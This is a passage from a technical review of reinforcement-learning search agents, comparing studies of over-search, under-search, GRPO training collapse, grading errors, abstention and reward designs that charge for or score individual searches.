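The model kept searching when searches helped and needed more of them when each one found less. It stopped when they returned random passages, even though the reward didn't penalize searching. A search that doesn't change the answer shouldn't affect the reward, so the random passages probably made answers worse, either by distracting the model or by using up its limited number of actions. The 0.241 average is lower than the 0.276 that the same base model reached when Jin and colleagues trained it without a search engine.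 An answer-only reward can therefore discourage harmful searches.

The trained models could also switch engines. The model trained with exact E5 scored 0.424 on Bamboogle with that engine and 0.560 with Google.

The benefit of search was less clear for long answers, which Jin and colleagues graded by F1, a measure of word overlap with a reference answer. On ASQA, a set of ambiguous questions, models trained with GRPO to search scored 0.057 to 0.068 higher than models trained without search, depending on model size. On ELI5, a set of open-ended questions, the models trained to search scored slightly lower at all three sizes, though F1 may miss improvements in open-ended explanations.

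### Why training increased searching in SAAS and reduced it in KARL

In a preliminary experiment reported in *SAAS*, Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that over-search increased when they trained a search agent with an answer-only reward. By step 50, nearly all rollouts included at least one search. The share of redundant searches rose throughout training and approached 50%. The description of the experiment does not name the model or explain how they judged when the evidence was sufficient.

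A later table in *SAAS* gives a much lower rate of over-search per step, 13% to 16%, for three models with answer-only training. This is compatible with the 50% because the two figures measure different things. The table counts a search as unnecessary if the model could have answered the query from memory in a way that agrees with the retrieved documents, whether or not it already had enough evidence for the whole question.

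The same three models averaged 2.2 to 2.9 searches per question, with a limit of five. They searched on every question they could have answered from memory. This habit may develop because GRPO compares rollouts within a group. Suppose two of five rollouts search and answer correctly, while three rely on memory and answer wrongly. The two get an advantage of 1.22 each and the other three get −0.82 each, so training makes searching more likely. The model can then also search on questions it could answer from memory. Once every rollout in a group includes a search, GRPO has no rollout that relied on memory to compare them with.

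Tang and colleagues found that the share of questions a model could answer from memory rose from 12.7% at step 100 of training to 24.3% at step 300. A model that keeps searching on the same questions will therefore make more unnecessary searches as training continues.

*KARL* appears to show the opposite effect. On the 87 questions for which the base model and both trained versions found all the required documents, the models searched less as accuracy rose.

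| Model | Average searches | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.5 Air, before training | 91 | 53% |
| KARL after one cycle | 52 | 64% |
| KARL after two cycles | 32 | 71% |

The paper is unclear about whether the averages in the middle column cover all searches or only those made after the model had found the last required document. The published figures are compatible with either reading. If the averages cover only the later searches, correct attempts must have averaged about 53, 27 and 22 searches, compared with 134, 96 and 57 for wrong ones.

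On that reading, most of the drop must have come from shorter searches in both correct and wrong attempts, rather than from the model getting more questions right. If accuracy had risen from 53% to 71% while correct and wrong attempts kept their original lengths, the average would have fallen only from 91 to about 76.

The 87 questions exclude any on which KARL stopped before finding all the evidence, so the analysis leaves out cases where searching less caused it to miss a document. The reduction in searching may therefore be less safe than it looks. KARL also gave up early more often than its base model, and some of the resulting failures would fall outside this sample.

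Part of the conflict with *SAAS* comes from comparing the share of searches that are redundant with the number that are. All three models in *KARL* made most of their searches after finding the required documents, so more than half of their searches were redundant even after training. That share is at least as high as in Tang and colleagues' experiment. But an agent that makes three searches, about half of them redundant, wastes only one or two. KARL's training could eliminate dozens of searches per question and still leave a larger share redundant.

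The counts did move in opposite directions, though. Search-R1 searched more as it trained, and so did a 3B model during a first stage of training in which Tang and colleagues rewarded only the answer. The main differences between the experiments are these:

| | Search-R1 and *SAAS* | KARL on BrowseComp-Plus |
|---|---|---|
| Habit before training | Little searching | Long searches, often up to the limit |
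| Typical question | One or a few facts | Many clues, scattered over documents |
| Limit | Four actions or five searches | 200 steps |
| Reward | Exact match or F1 | 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one |
| Searching after training | More | Less |

The same reward can favor more searching in one model and less in another, and the best explanation is how each model behaved before training. Training strengthens whatever distinguishes successful rollouts from failed ones. For a small model that tends to answer from memory, that difference is searching. GLM 4.5 Air often used all 200 steps without settling on an answer, and its successful rollouts tended to be the ones that stopped sooner.

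KARL's training provides some support for this. After one cycle, the median length of its training attempts fell from 50 steps to 20 on questions in the style of BrowseComp-Plus, but rose from 4 to 6 on biomedical questions that need a report. The model and the training algorithm were the same, so neither can explain why one median fell and the other rose. However, the reports earn partial credit for each expected fact, which may make extra searches more useful. Databricks also generated new questions for the second cycle, so each task's two medians come from different questions.

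Databricks trained a separate version of KARL only on questions in the BrowseComp-Plus style. It was compared with the base model on the same synthetic questions, all of which the base model had solved in all 16 attempts. Average length fell from 51.1 steps before training to 36.3 after. The training had excluded these questions, so the model had learned to finish sooner on more than its training questions.

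Question length alone is a weaker explanation, because long questions leave more room both to cut searches and to add them. The limit matters more directly for KARL, whose training penalizes attempts that reach 200 steps without an answer. In Tang and colleagues' tests, the models averaged 2.2 to 2.9 searches, which left most attempts some way below the limit of five. That limit would seldom have forced the models to search less, except perhaps on 2WikiMultiHopQA, where the 7B model averaged 3.86.

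The type of reward cannot explain the clash, because all these rewards depend only on the final output. Models trained with such rewards can search different amounts even on similar questions. In Tang and colleagues' tests, a 7B instruct model they trained with GRPO made 2.94 searches per question, while Search-R1 of the same size made 1.25. The two differed in details such as the limit and the use of F1, and chance differences between training runs may also have contributed.

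KARL's training algorithm may have contributed to its shorter searches. Unlike the GRPO formula for Search-R1, KARL's loss does not divide by length, so long failures are penalized as much per token as short ones. Databricks also splits long attempts into segments, so the model can get several negative examples from a long failure but only one positive example from a short success.

KARL may also have searched less because its summaries of earlier results kept more information. Training rewards these summaries along with the searches, and Databricks tested the two skills separately by using one model to search and another to summarize.

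| Model that searches | GLM 4.5 Air compresses | Trained version compresses |
|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.5 Air | 0.44 | 0.54 |
| Trained version | 0.46 | 0.57 |

Replacing only the searching model raised BrowseComp-Plus accuracy by 0.02, while replacing only the compressing model raised it by 0.10, so better summaries account for most of the gain. Better summaries could also reduce repeated searches, since a model that keeps a fact in its summary need not look it up again. A model that searches less has therefore not necessarily become better at judging when it has enough evidence.

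Training shortened KARL's searches and also made them more varied. Over the same number of queries, the trained model retrieved 37% more distinct documents than GLM 4.5 Air on BrowseComp-Plus and 8% more on the biomedical questions. Training did not directly reward variety, but a query that returns new documents is more likely to lead to a right answer than one that repeats old results.

None of these experiments varies only how often the model searches before training. A direct test would take two versions of one model, one that rarely searches and one that searches up to the limit, and train both on the same questions. If the explanation is right, their search counts should move toward each other.

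### Training collapse

GRPO training sometimes collapses, meaning the reward suddenly drops to zero. Deng, Li and colleagues (2025) reproduced this in *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* with the base and instruct versions of Qwen2.5 3B and 7B. All four models collapsed within 300 steps.

Deng and colleagues trace the problem to the probability that the model assigns to its own correct rollouts. Training should raise this probability. To check whether it does, they measure the change in its logarithm after an update:

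$$\Delta=\ln\pi_{\text{after}}(y)-\ln\pi_{\text{before}}(y)$$

Here *y* is the text the model wrote in a correct rollout, excluding the retrieved passages. If the rollout becomes half as likely, Δ is about −0.69. Deng and colleagues call it "lazy likelihood displacement" when Δ is negative or close to zero even though the rollout earned a positive advantage.

In the run described in most detail, the decline had three phases. At first, the reward rose but correct rollouts became no more likely. From about step 60 to step 120, correct rollouts became steadily less likely while the reward kept rising. After step 120, their probability fell sharply, the updates grew very large and training broke down. Someone watching only the reward would have seen no problem until late in the run.

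The likely cause is that right and wrong rollouts often begin the same way. Suppose a model searches for "composer of Hansel and Gretel opera" in two rollouts. In the first, it correctly answers "Siegburg". In the second, it confuses the composer with the singer and answers "Madras". GRPO reinforces the opening query in the first rollout and penalizes it in the second, although the query was equally good in both.

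If all the rollouts in a group began with the same query, these pushes would roughly cancel, because the advantages in a group add up to zero. But rollouts are usually similar, not identical. Deng and colleagues prove that penalties on wrong rollouts can outweigh the reinforcement of right ones when the model represents the two kinds similarly and assigns low probability to the wrong ones. Less probable tokens produce larger updates, so as correct text also becomes less probable, the updates grow and lower its probability further.

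They found both conditions in practice. By step 140, about 60% of wrong rollouts from a 3B instruct model began with a search that retrieved the same documents as a correct rollout. The probability of the first query fell faster than that of the model's next action, and the model eventually wrote random text instead of queries. Retrieved passages worsened the problem because the model assigned lower probabilities to what it wrote after reading unfamiliar text, and this effect grew with each search.

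Another test applied a single GRPO update for each question to the model at different points in training and measured the change in the probability of the correct rollouts (Δ). Between steps 120 and 140, this probability fell on more than half the questions, which ties the decline to the GRPO updates themselves.

The number of searches and the response length stayed nearly constant before the collapse, while the model rapidly became less certain in its choice of words. Collapse is therefore a different problem from over-search, and limiting searches would not necessarily prevent it.

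Search-R1's results with different group sizes fit this explanation. Jin and colleagues trained the 7B base model with groups of one, three and five rollouts, and the average test scores were 0.410, 0.363 and 0.350, respectively. With larger groups, the model learned faster but training was more likely to collapse. In a group of one, the rollout has no others to be compared with, so GRPO reduces to an older method called REINFORCE. If the software then uses the exact-match score directly as the advantage, a wrong rollout gets 0 and adds nothing to the policy gradient, so it can't make a similar correct rollout less likely.

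To prevent collapse, Deng and colleagues added a term to the loss that protects rollouts with an advantage of zero or more:

$$L=L_{\text{GRPO}}+\frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_{a}\mathbf{1}[a\text{ became less likely}]\sum_{k\in a}\max\!\big(0,\;\ln\pi_{\text{old}}(y_k)-\ln\pi(y_k)\big)$$

An action *a* is one stretch of the model's own writing, such as the reasoning and query before a search, and *N* is the number of tokens in the protected rollouts. The term does nothing if an action became more likely overall. Otherwise, it penalizes only the tokens *y*<sub>k</sub> whose probability fell. Here λ sets the strength of the protection and is unrelated to the format reward.

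For the 3B instruct model, training without the term collapsed around step 200. A λ of 0.01 delayed the collapse to about step 220, and a λ of 0.2 prevented it. With the term, the 7B base model averaged 0.480, compared with 0.350 for Search-R1 trained with GRPO and 0.431 for Search-R1 trained with PPO. Deng and colleagues limited their model to three turns, one fewer than Search-R1 had, so a larger search budget cannot explain the gain.

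The change prevented collapse in all four models, which is stronger evidence about the cause than the falling probabilities alone. The mechanism is still not fully settled, because the extra term also limits how far each update can move the model, and that might steady training for other reasons. Other researchers have blamed collapse on small differences between the software that generates rollouts and the software that trains on them. Both problems could occur in the same run.

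Even when training was stable, models did not always learn to search enough. With protection, the 3B base model still tended to search only once, and its average was 0.360. Deng and colleagues then weakened the protection for the words of the final answer so that the extra term would do less to preserve a habit of answering too soon, and the average rose to 0.440. Most of the gain came on multi-hop questions, where the average rose from 0.240 to 0.372. Both runs used the same reward, so the answer-only reward alone does not explain why the first model tended to stop after one search.

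### Correct answers that score zero

Training can also penalize a useful search when the grader rejects a valid answer, as exact match would in the Weezer trace. The reference answer there was the album's nickname. If other rollouts for the same question gave the nickname, GRPO would assign a negative advantage to the rollout that gave the actual title, discouraging its search as well as its answer.

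Results from different graders suggest that it isn't rare for exact match to reject a correct answer because of its wording. When Tang and colleagues had GPT-4 judge whether each answer was equivalent to the reference, the 3B instruct version of Search-R1 averaged 41.2% over the seven question sets. Jin and colleagues had reported exact-match averages of 32.5% with PPO and 33.6% with GRPO for models of that type. The comparison is rough, because Tang and colleagues may have tested a different training run, and a model judge can accept wrong answers. But if even part of the gap comes from correct answers worded differently, exact match counts a noticeable share of successful searches as failures during training.

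## Experiments that remove, limit or lengthen the search

To find out what a search contributes, researchers rerun the model with one search removed, with a limit on the number of searches, or with the model made to continue after it tries to stop.

### Two tests for avoidable searches

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Search Wisely*, removed searches one at a time from traces by the 7B version of Search-R1 and by R1-Searcher, a similar agent. Their test has four steps:

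1. A reasoning model, QwQ-32B, splits the trace into steps. A search step contains some reasoning, a query and the results.
2. Software keeps the trace up to the end of the reasoning in that step and deletes the query, its results and everything after them.
3. The software adds an instruction that begins "I will use my own knowledge to answer this query", and the agent continues without searching.
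4. QwQ-32B compares the new answer with the one the agent gave after searching. If the two are equivalent, the step counts as over-search.

On four multi-hop question sets, the test flagged 27.7% of Search-R1's search steps and 20.2% of R1-Searcher's.

Earlier results stay in the agent's context, so the test can catch searches for facts the agent already knew as well as searches for facts it had already retrieved. Suppose an agent reads that the composer Humperdinck came from Siegburg and then searches for his birthplace. Without the second search, the agent can still copy "Siegburg" from the earlier passage, so that search counts as over-search even if the agent didn't know the fact before reading the passage.

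But the 27.7% is not the share of searches that Search-R1 should have skipped, because the test checks only whether two answers match. Wu and colleagues describe the flagged steps as ones the agent could have answered correctly without searching, but the test also flags steps where the agent gives the same wrong answer both times. It also flags every verification search that confirms the agent's answer, including those that could have overturned it.

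Several of the same researchers then designed a faster test that could run during training. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *HiPRAG*, object that the added instruction can clash with the agent's own reasoning, and that regenerating a step late in a long trace is expensive. Their replacement has three steps:

1. The agent writes every step in a fixed format that ends with a short conclusion, so a simple program can separate the steps.
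2. The program gives the query to the same agent as a standalone question, without the earlier trace or any search results.
3. GPT-4.1 mini compares the agent's answer with the conclusion of the original step. If they are equivalent, the step counts as over-search.

This version tests only the agent's memory. In the Siegburg example, an agent that had never learned Humperdinck's birthplace would fail the standalone question, so the test would count its second search as necessary. The test finds unnecessary searches but can miss redundant ones. A manual check of 200 traces agreed with 98.3% of the test's decisions, but it would not reveal the missed searches if the checkers used the same definition.

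A published trace shows how the memory test could miss a repeated search. A 3B agent had to find the birthplace of the performer of "Slow Down (Lacy J. Dalton Song)". It overlooked the name in parentheses, searched for the performer of "Slow Down" and found three other artists. It then sent nearly the same query, got the same three names, and looked up each artist's birthplace. Wu and colleagues report that the agent could answer the last of these five queries, about Selena Gomez, from memory. The second search was the most clearly unnecessary, but the test would flag it only if the agent could name the same three artists from memory.

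### Why the over-search rates disagree

The abstract of *HiPRAG* says over-search fell from more than 27% to 2.3%. The first figure comes from the older test in *Search Wisely* and the second from the newer test, so the two are not directly comparable.

| | *Search Wisely* | *HiPRAG* |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent sees when it answers again | The trace so far, with earlier results | The query alone |
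| Over-search it can detect | Unnecessary and redundant | Mainly unnecessary |
| Question sets | Four multi-hop | The same four and three single-fact sets |
| Rate without a reward for search decisions | 20.2% to 27.7% | 3.8% to 8.4% |

The model that reached 2.3% has its own baseline, trained in the same way but without the reward for good search decisions. That baseline over-searched in 5.2% of its search steps, so the reward cut the rate by a little more than half. This may overstate the reduction. When each of the seven question sets counts equally, the average rate is 4.5% for the baseline and 2.7% for the trained model, a cut of 40%.

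The choice of questions does not explain the gap between the two tests, because the same baseline's rates on the four multi-hop sets alone range from 0.9% to 8.7%, far below 20%. The missing context is a more likely cause, but the output format, the training and the judge also differed. Tang and colleagues' rate of 13% to 16% also relies on what the model can answer from memory, which suggests that these other differences matter too. Running both tests on the same traces would separate the effects.

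The search counts also suggest that the newer test misses some unnecessary searches. With a 3B model, HiPRAG's training cut the average number of searches per question by 0.70, from 2.45 to 1.75, while accuracy rose. A baseline of the same type over-searched in 6.1% of search steps, or only about 0.15 searches per question. The test would therefore not have flagged most of the searches that training eliminated. Some of these were probably redundant, and the agent may have avoided others by planning better, as it did on the "Slow Down" question after training.

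Both studies also measure under-search as the error rate in steps where the agent did not search. In *Search Wisely*, this rate was 34% for Search-R1 and 63% for R1-Searcher. These figures are rough, since a step can also be wrong because of faulty reasoning that a search would not have fixed.

*Search Wisely* also compares the number of searches with the number of facts a question requires. Search-R1 made more searches than there were required facts on 51% of MuSiQue questions, which Wu and colleagues take as a sign of over-search. However, it answered only 17% of those questions correctly, compared with 31% of questions where the numbers matched. Many of the extra searches may have been retries after a failed search.

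### Search and abstention

A model can also search when no search could produce an answer. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test of almost 1,200 questions, half of them unanswerable. Some of the unanswerable questions ask about the future ("Who won the 2030 World Cup in football?"), some rest on a false premise ("How many eggs do tigers lay?"), and others leave out necessary information, such as which Georgia is meant in "What is the capital of Georgia?" The researchers matched these with answerable questions of similar length and topic. A correct response to an unanswerable question is to abstain, which here includes asking for clarification.

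Nine models answered the questions with and without a search engine. With search, average accuracy on answerable questions rose 13.3 percentage points, from 55.5% to 68.8%, while correct abstention on unanswerable ones fell 7.0 points, from 54.7% to 47.7%. Xie and colleagues report these changes as 24.0% and 12.8%, relative to the starting values.

Most of that loss comes from one small model, Hermes3-3B, whose abstention rate fell from 60.8% to 27.5%. The other eight models lost only about 2.5 points on average, and one, Kimi K2, abstained slightly more often with search. The gain on answerable questions is more consistent, since all nine models improved.

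In most models, instructions affected abstention more than access to search did. Telling six of the models to consider abstaining raised correct abstention from 50.2% to 60.2% and lowered accuracy on answerable questions by only 1.5 points. The cost per correct response fell by about a quarter. So at least part of the failure to abstain comes from models treating every question as one they are supposed to answer. Earlier questions in a conversation can strengthen this tendency, as GPT-4o mini abstained less often when they had all been answerable.

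### Allowing one model between 0 and 19 searches

To compare benefits with costs, Xie and colleagues use tokens per correctness, the total cost of all responses divided by the number of correct ones:

$$\mathrm{TPC}=\frac{\sum_q\left(g_q+0.25\,x_q+500\,s_q\right)}{\text{number of correct responses}}$$

For each question *q*, *g* is the number of tokens the model wrote, *x* the number it read and *s* the number of searches. If the model writes 200 tokens, reads 1,200 and searches once, the total is 200 + 300 + 500 = 1,000. If half of such responses are correct, the total per correct response is 2,000.

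The weight of 500 seems too low. Xie and colleagues base it on a price of $5 per thousand searches and $0.60 per million tokens written, but at those prices one search costs as much as about 8,300 tokens. The measure therefore understates the cost of searching through a paid service, though a local search engine could be much cheaper.

They then varied the number of searches that OpenAI's o4-mini could make. Overall accuracy in the table is the average of accuracy on answerable questions and the rate of correct abstention on unanswerable ones.

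| Searches allowed | Overall accuracy | Cost per correct response |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57.40% | 722 |
| 1 | 59.85% | 3,527 |
| 3 | 60.85% | 4,661 |
| 7 | 60.70% | 6,510 |
| 11 | 60.80% | 7,666 |
| 19 | 60.05% | 9,120 |

Accuracy on answerable questions rose sharply with the first search and peaked at around seven searches. Correct abstention fell from 52.3% with no searches to 46.3% with up to 19. These trends offset each other, so overall accuracy hardly changed once the model could search three times. With about 1,200 questions, differences of a few tenths of a point could easily be due to chance, so neither three nor seven is a precise optimum.

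A search can be worthwhile even if it raises the number of tokens used per correct response. Xie and colleagues count it as over-search when token use grows faster than accuracy, even if accuracy is still improving. The rule for valuing a search depends instead on the tokens used for each *additional* correct response. Multiplying tokens per correct response by overall accuracy gives an average of about 414 tokens per question with no searches and 2,111 with one. The additional 1,697 tokens raised accuracy by 2.45 points, or one more correct response for roughly 69,000 tokens. Moving from one search to three took about 73,000 tokens per additional correct response. Whether that is too many depends on the value of a correct answer. Beyond three searches, token use kept rising with no overall gain in accuracy, so the higher limits had no benefit on this mixture of questions.

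The overall figures depend heavily on the mixture of questions, half of which had no answer. For someone who asks mostly answerable questions, a higher limit would work better than these figures suggest.

o4-mini also searched far more in this test than in the main comparison. There, with up to ten searches allowed, it averaged only 0.41 searches on the questions it handled correctly, and each correct response had a cost of about 1,020. In the experiment with limits, the cost was about 7,490 when the limit was nine. The two settings evidently differed in more than the limit, so the table describes a model that uses much more of its search allowance.

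Reasoning for longer brought little benefit either. Raising o4-mini's effort setting from low to high almost tripled the cost, but increased accuracy on answerable questions by only 0.5 points and reduced correct abstention by 1.2 points.

### Cutting the search short after the fact

Xie and colleagues also estimated how many searches each correct response had needed. They cut the model's sequence of searches after each one and made the model respond with only the results up to that point. They took the smallest number of searches that still gave a correct response as the number needed. Six models averaged 0.620 searches and needed 0.364, so they made about 70.5% more searches than necessary.

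The models made an average of 0.620 searches per question, of which 0.256 were surplus, or only about one for every four questions. About 41% of the searches were therefore avoidable, not 70.5%.

Xie and colleagues prefer not to use this as their main measure because it needs many reruns per question and excludes searches on questions the model got wrong. They also warn that a model can be correct for the wrong reasons, or switch between correct and incorrect responses as new results arrive. Their estimate treats the first correct response as the ideal stopping point, even if that response was a guess. If a model would have guessed "Siegburg" without evidence and then searched to make sure, the estimate counts that search as excess.

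They also argue that no single threshold for over-search can suit every use. A search that is excessive in casual conversation may be justified in medical diagnosis, and legal research may call for an exhaustive one.

### The same question with and without more searching

*SearchHorizonBench* measures how much an agent can expect to gain by searching further from a given point. Ning and colleagues save the agent's state, meaning everything it has read and written so far, and continue from it in two ways. In one, the agent must answer without searching again, and in the other it may first search up to three more times. Each continuation runs four times, and repeated queries return stored results, so differences between runs come from the model.

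A DeepSeek model correctly said where the poet Leonard Nathan was born in one of four runs without searching and in all four with searching, an estimated gain of 75 percentage points. But with so few runs, chance alone can produce large differences. A model with a 50% chance of success whether or not it searches might be right once in one set of four runs and three times in the other.

To separate real variation from this noise, Ning and colleagues estimate the square of each question's true gain by multiplying the results of different runs. For four runs of each kind,

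$$\hat\theta=\frac{\sum_{i\neq j}Y^S_iY^S_j}{12}+\frac{\sum_{i\neq j}Y^T_iY^T_j}{12}-2\,\bar Y^S\,\bar Y^T$$

where *Y* is 1 for a correct run and 0 otherwise, *S* marks runs with searching, *T* marks runs without it, and a bar denotes an average. In the Nathan example, every pair of search runs contains two correct answers, so the first term is 1. No pair of runs without searching does, so the second is 0. The last term is 2 × 1 × 0.25 = 0.5, which leaves 0.5. Squaring the observed gain of 0.75 would give 0.5625, a figure inflated by chance.

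Over 1,632 questions, the average gain was 5.7 points, with a standard deviation of 21.4 points, calculated from an average squared gain of 0.0490. Searching therefore helps a lot on some questions and does little or even harm on others. The four-hop results call for some caution because they come from only 32 questions but carry a fifth of the weight.

A model that could tell these questions apart could decide when to search, but none of the predictors came close. A language model's own forecasts of the gain were less accurate than assuming the average gain for every question. The best predictor fitted to earlier runs, which used facts about the dataset and the number of hops, explained 1.5% of the variance in the gain. Predictors trained on up to 1,100 questions from the same model and search engine explained at most 0.7%.

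The forecasts contained useful information about how difficult a question was, but almost none about whether searching would help. Assuming the average past success rates for every question gave a squared error of 0.2145, while the forecasts gave 0.1797 after Ning and colleagues corrected them using past results. Of that improvement, 99.9% came from predicting how likely the model was to succeed overall, rather than the difference that searching would make.

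Better predictions would help. Ning and colleagues gave a selection rule the results of two trial runs of each option, without counting the tokens those runs used, then scored its choice on the other two runs. With half a point deducted per thousand tokens, the rule beat the best fixed policy by 2.49 points. A more realistic rule has to count the tokens used to gather its information. One such rule answers twice without searching, stops if the answers agree and searches if they differ. Compared with always searching, it used 1,241 fewer tokens per question, even counting the two trial answers. But success fell by 1.87 points, for a net loss of 1.25 points.

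These tests cover only stated forecasts, simple features of the text and a small text-encoding model, so they do not rule out better predictors. A trained agent might use information in its internal activity that none of these capture.

### Stopping when the evidence covers every claim

An agent doesn't need to predict the gain if it can recognize when it has all the evidence. *HALT* (Roh and Han, 2026) adds a separate check to an agent without changing the agent. The check starts from a list of claims that the evidence must support. For the *Hansel and Gretel* question, one claim would be about who composed the opera and the other about where that person was born.

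After each search, a 3B model trained for this task compares every claim with each newly retrieved sentence and labels the pair as a match, a partial match or no match. HALT keeps the best label for each claim and stops the agent only when every claim has a match, so a single strong passage about the composer is not enough.

The method's main practical difficulty is that the list of claims has to exist before the search begins. Roh and Han tested ideal claims, taken from the benchmark's annotations of the necessary facts, and claims generated by a 3B model that saw only the question. A real user would not have the annotations, and the generated claims can be poor. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with the ideal claims, the generated ones scored 0.70 on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 0.46 on HotpotQA. HALT also cannot revise its list when a search reveals that the question needs a different fact.

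HALT was tested on an agent that follows written instructions to break a question into smaller ones and was not trained to search by reinforcement learning. With a 3B model, the agent used its full budget of eight rounds on 78% to 88% of questions. The table shows how much HALT shortened the agent's searches.

| Question set | Fewer rounds, ideal claims | Fewer rounds, generated claims | Change in exact match, ideal claims |
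|---|---|---|---|
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 37% | 17% | +1.5 points |
| HotpotQA | 45% | 18% | −0.9 points |
| MuSiQue | 20% | 2% | +0.3 points |

With generated claims, accuracy also stayed within the two-point margin that Roh and Han set. Much of the 3B agent's searching was therefore redundant, although HALT avoided far less of it with generated claims. HALT reduced the average time per HotpotQA question from 47 seconds to 41 with generated claims and to 31 with ideal ones. It increased the total number of tokens processed, because checking claims against sentences takes more tokens than it saves, but those tokens are quick to process.

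The test conditions favored HALT, since each question came with a small collection that always contained the evidence. When the agent searched all of Wikipedia instead, HALT stopped it on only 6.4% of HotpotQA questions, down from 67.6% with the small collections, and saved just 4% of the rounds, even with ideal claims. Stopping so rarely seems appropriate, since exact match was 39% on the questions where HALT stopped the agent, compared with 11% over all the questions.

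In these experiments, a separate model extracted the answers from the retrieved text, so the results measure whether the evidence was good enough for that model. This isn't quite the same as whether the agent would have answered well.

### Making the agent continue

The same check can also show when an agent searches too little. A 7B version of the agent nearly always stopped by itself, but on 51% of HotpotQA questions, 64% of 2WikiMultiHopQA questions and 79% of MuSiQue questions, it stopped before the evidence supported every claim. Roh and Han made it keep searching on those questions until every claim had support or it had used all eight rounds.

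On the 511 HotpotQA questions where this happened, exact match rose from 16.2% to 32.3%. Always continuing to the eighth round gave 31.1%, so extra rounds after the claims had support did not help. Across all questions, including those where the agent had stopped with enough evidence, continuing selectively added 8.2 points on HotpotQA, 2.7 on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 4.3 on MuSiQue. With generated claims, the gains were 7.1, 2.8 and 3.6 points, so this use of HALT depends much less on ideal claims than shortening searches does.

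The agent, the questions and the document collection stayed the same, so this is good evidence that the agent had been stopping too soon. The gains were largest on questions where continuing the search completed the evidence. On HotpotQA, those questions improved by 26.2 points and the others by 2.7. Part of that difference may reflect difficulty, since questions whose evidence is easy to find are probably also easier to answer.

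A general rule to search less would be a mistake, because the 3B and 7B agents received the same kind of instructions and the same questions, yet one needed to stop sooner and the other needed to continue.

Longer searches can help more on questions with scattered evidence. On BrowseComp-Plus, gpt-oss-20B was more than twice as accurate at the setting where it searched most, though it also reasoned for longer. *ABSeeker* (2026) describes a 4-billion-parameter agent whose training scores each step separately. As training went on, this method produced longer searches and better results on BrowseComp than the comparison method, and the finished agent scored 55.3%. Because the step scoring also changed, the longer searches may have resulted from better training and may explain only part of the higher accuracy.

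Both results make it risky to apply o4-mini's limit of three or seven searches to hard web questions, though neither isolates the effect of allowing more searches. The answerable questions given to o4-mini came from sets such as Natural Questions and HotpotQA, where one or two facts are usually enough. On a BrowseComp-Plus question, an agent may have to rule out several candidates before it finds any evidence. A cleaner test would vary one model's search limit on BrowseComp-Plus, keep its reasoning effort fixed, and record whether each additional search found new evidence or only lengthened the context.

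## Training experiments that also reward or penalise searches

An answer-only reward makes searching free, so the simplest remedy for over-search is to charge for it. With a fixed charge *c*, a rollout that makes *N* searches scores

$$R=r-cN$$

where *r* is its score for the answer. Tang and colleagues tried a fixed charge in a preliminary experiment for *SAAS*. The model came to make far fewer searches, but it was less accurate than a model trained on answers alone, and its training collapsed around step 250. They conclude that it had stopped making searches it needed.

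The collapse by itself is weak evidence, since the answer-only GRPO runs that Deng and colleagues studied also collapsed within 300 steps. But the way GRPO calculates advantages suggests why a fixed penalty per search would suppress useful searches. Suppose five rollouts all answer a hard question wrongly, after 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 searches. Under an answer-only reward they all score 0, so GRPO has no differences to learn from. With a penalty of 0.05 per search, they score between 0 and −0.20, and GRPO turns these scores into advantages of 1.41, 0.71, 0, −0.71 and −1.41. A smaller penalty doesn't help, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which shrinks along with the penalty. Training would therefore teach the model to guess without searching on the questions it cannot yet answer. As it searches less, it fails more often, so more groups of rollouts train it to search less.

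Using a fixed penalty per search also assumes that the same penalty suits every question and model. Sun, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *AutoSearch*, tested this by instructing Qwen2.5 models to make an exact number of searches. The 14B model came close to its best score on Natural Questions after one search, but on the multi-hop set Bamboogle it needed three, and further searches lowered its score. On Bamboogle, the 7B model did best with two searches, while the 3B model was still improving at the highest number tested. A penalty large enough to stop a second search on Natural Questions might also stop a search that the model needs on Bamboogle.

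Other designs therefore try to reward or penalize searches selectively.

### Rewarding confident queries

β-GRPO, the method Wu and colleagues introduced in *Search Wisely*, uses the model's confidence in its own queries. For every token in a query, the model assigns a probability before writing it. The reward depends on the lowest of these probabilities:

$$R=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if the answer is right and }\min_k p_k>\beta\\0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

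Here *p*<sub>k</sub> is the probability of the *k*th query token in the rollout, and β is a threshold set to 0.4. A right answer scores 0, the same as a wrong answer, if the least likely query token had a probability of 0.35. It scores 1 if the model didn't search.

The idea came from a test of four 3B versions of Search-R1 on four multi-hop question sets. Wu and colleagues sampled five responses per question and compared the more confident ones with the less confident ones. The more confident responses scored higher in ten of the sixteen comparisons and tied in the other six.

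Training a model from scratch with the β-GRPO reward failed because the model never learned to search effectively. Early in training, the model's queries are presumably uncertain, so even successful attempts would often earn no reward. Wu and colleagues started from a trained 3B Search-R1 and continued training it with either the ordinary reward or β-GRPO. Average exact match over seven question sets was 0.309 with the ordinary reward and 0.344 with β-GRPO. Thresholds of 0.2 and 0.6 gave 0.341 and 0.336, so the exact threshold matters little.

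Over-search fell only slightly on the multi-hop sets, with the share of avoidable searches going from 21.1% to 19.9%. The error rate in steps without a search fell more, from 42.0% to 34.7%. A plausible reason is that the probability of a query's words measures how sure the model is of its wording, not whether it needs the result. A model can be very confident in a query that repeats a settled fact. In the published example, the new reward led the β-GRPO model to search for "in what Country is Sul America Esporte Clube in", which nearly copies the question, with a confidence of 0.99. The comparison model should have searched too, but it didn't and never gave a definite answer.

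β-GRPO does put some indirect pressure on the number of searches. Each additional query adds tokens, and the lowest probability in a rollout can only stay the same or fall.

### Rewarding the share of good steps

In HiPRAG, Wu and colleagues score each step of the model's reasoning separately. A search step counts as good unless the model could have answered the query from memory. A step without a search counts as good if another language model, GPT-5 mini, finds its reasoning and conclusion correct. The reward is

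$$R=0.8A+0.2F+0.4\,A\,F\,\frac{N_{\text{good}}}{N}$$

where *A* is 1 for a right answer, *F* is 1 for the correct format, and *N*<sub>good</sub>/*N* is the share of good steps. A right, well-formatted trace with three good steps out of four earns 0.8 + 0.2 + 0.3 = 1.3. A wrong but well-formatted trace earns 0.2, however good its steps were. A right, well-formatted trace with no good steps still earns 1.0, so the model cannot gain by giving up a right answer to avoid a search. The fixed charge lacks this protection when several searches cost more than the answer is worth.

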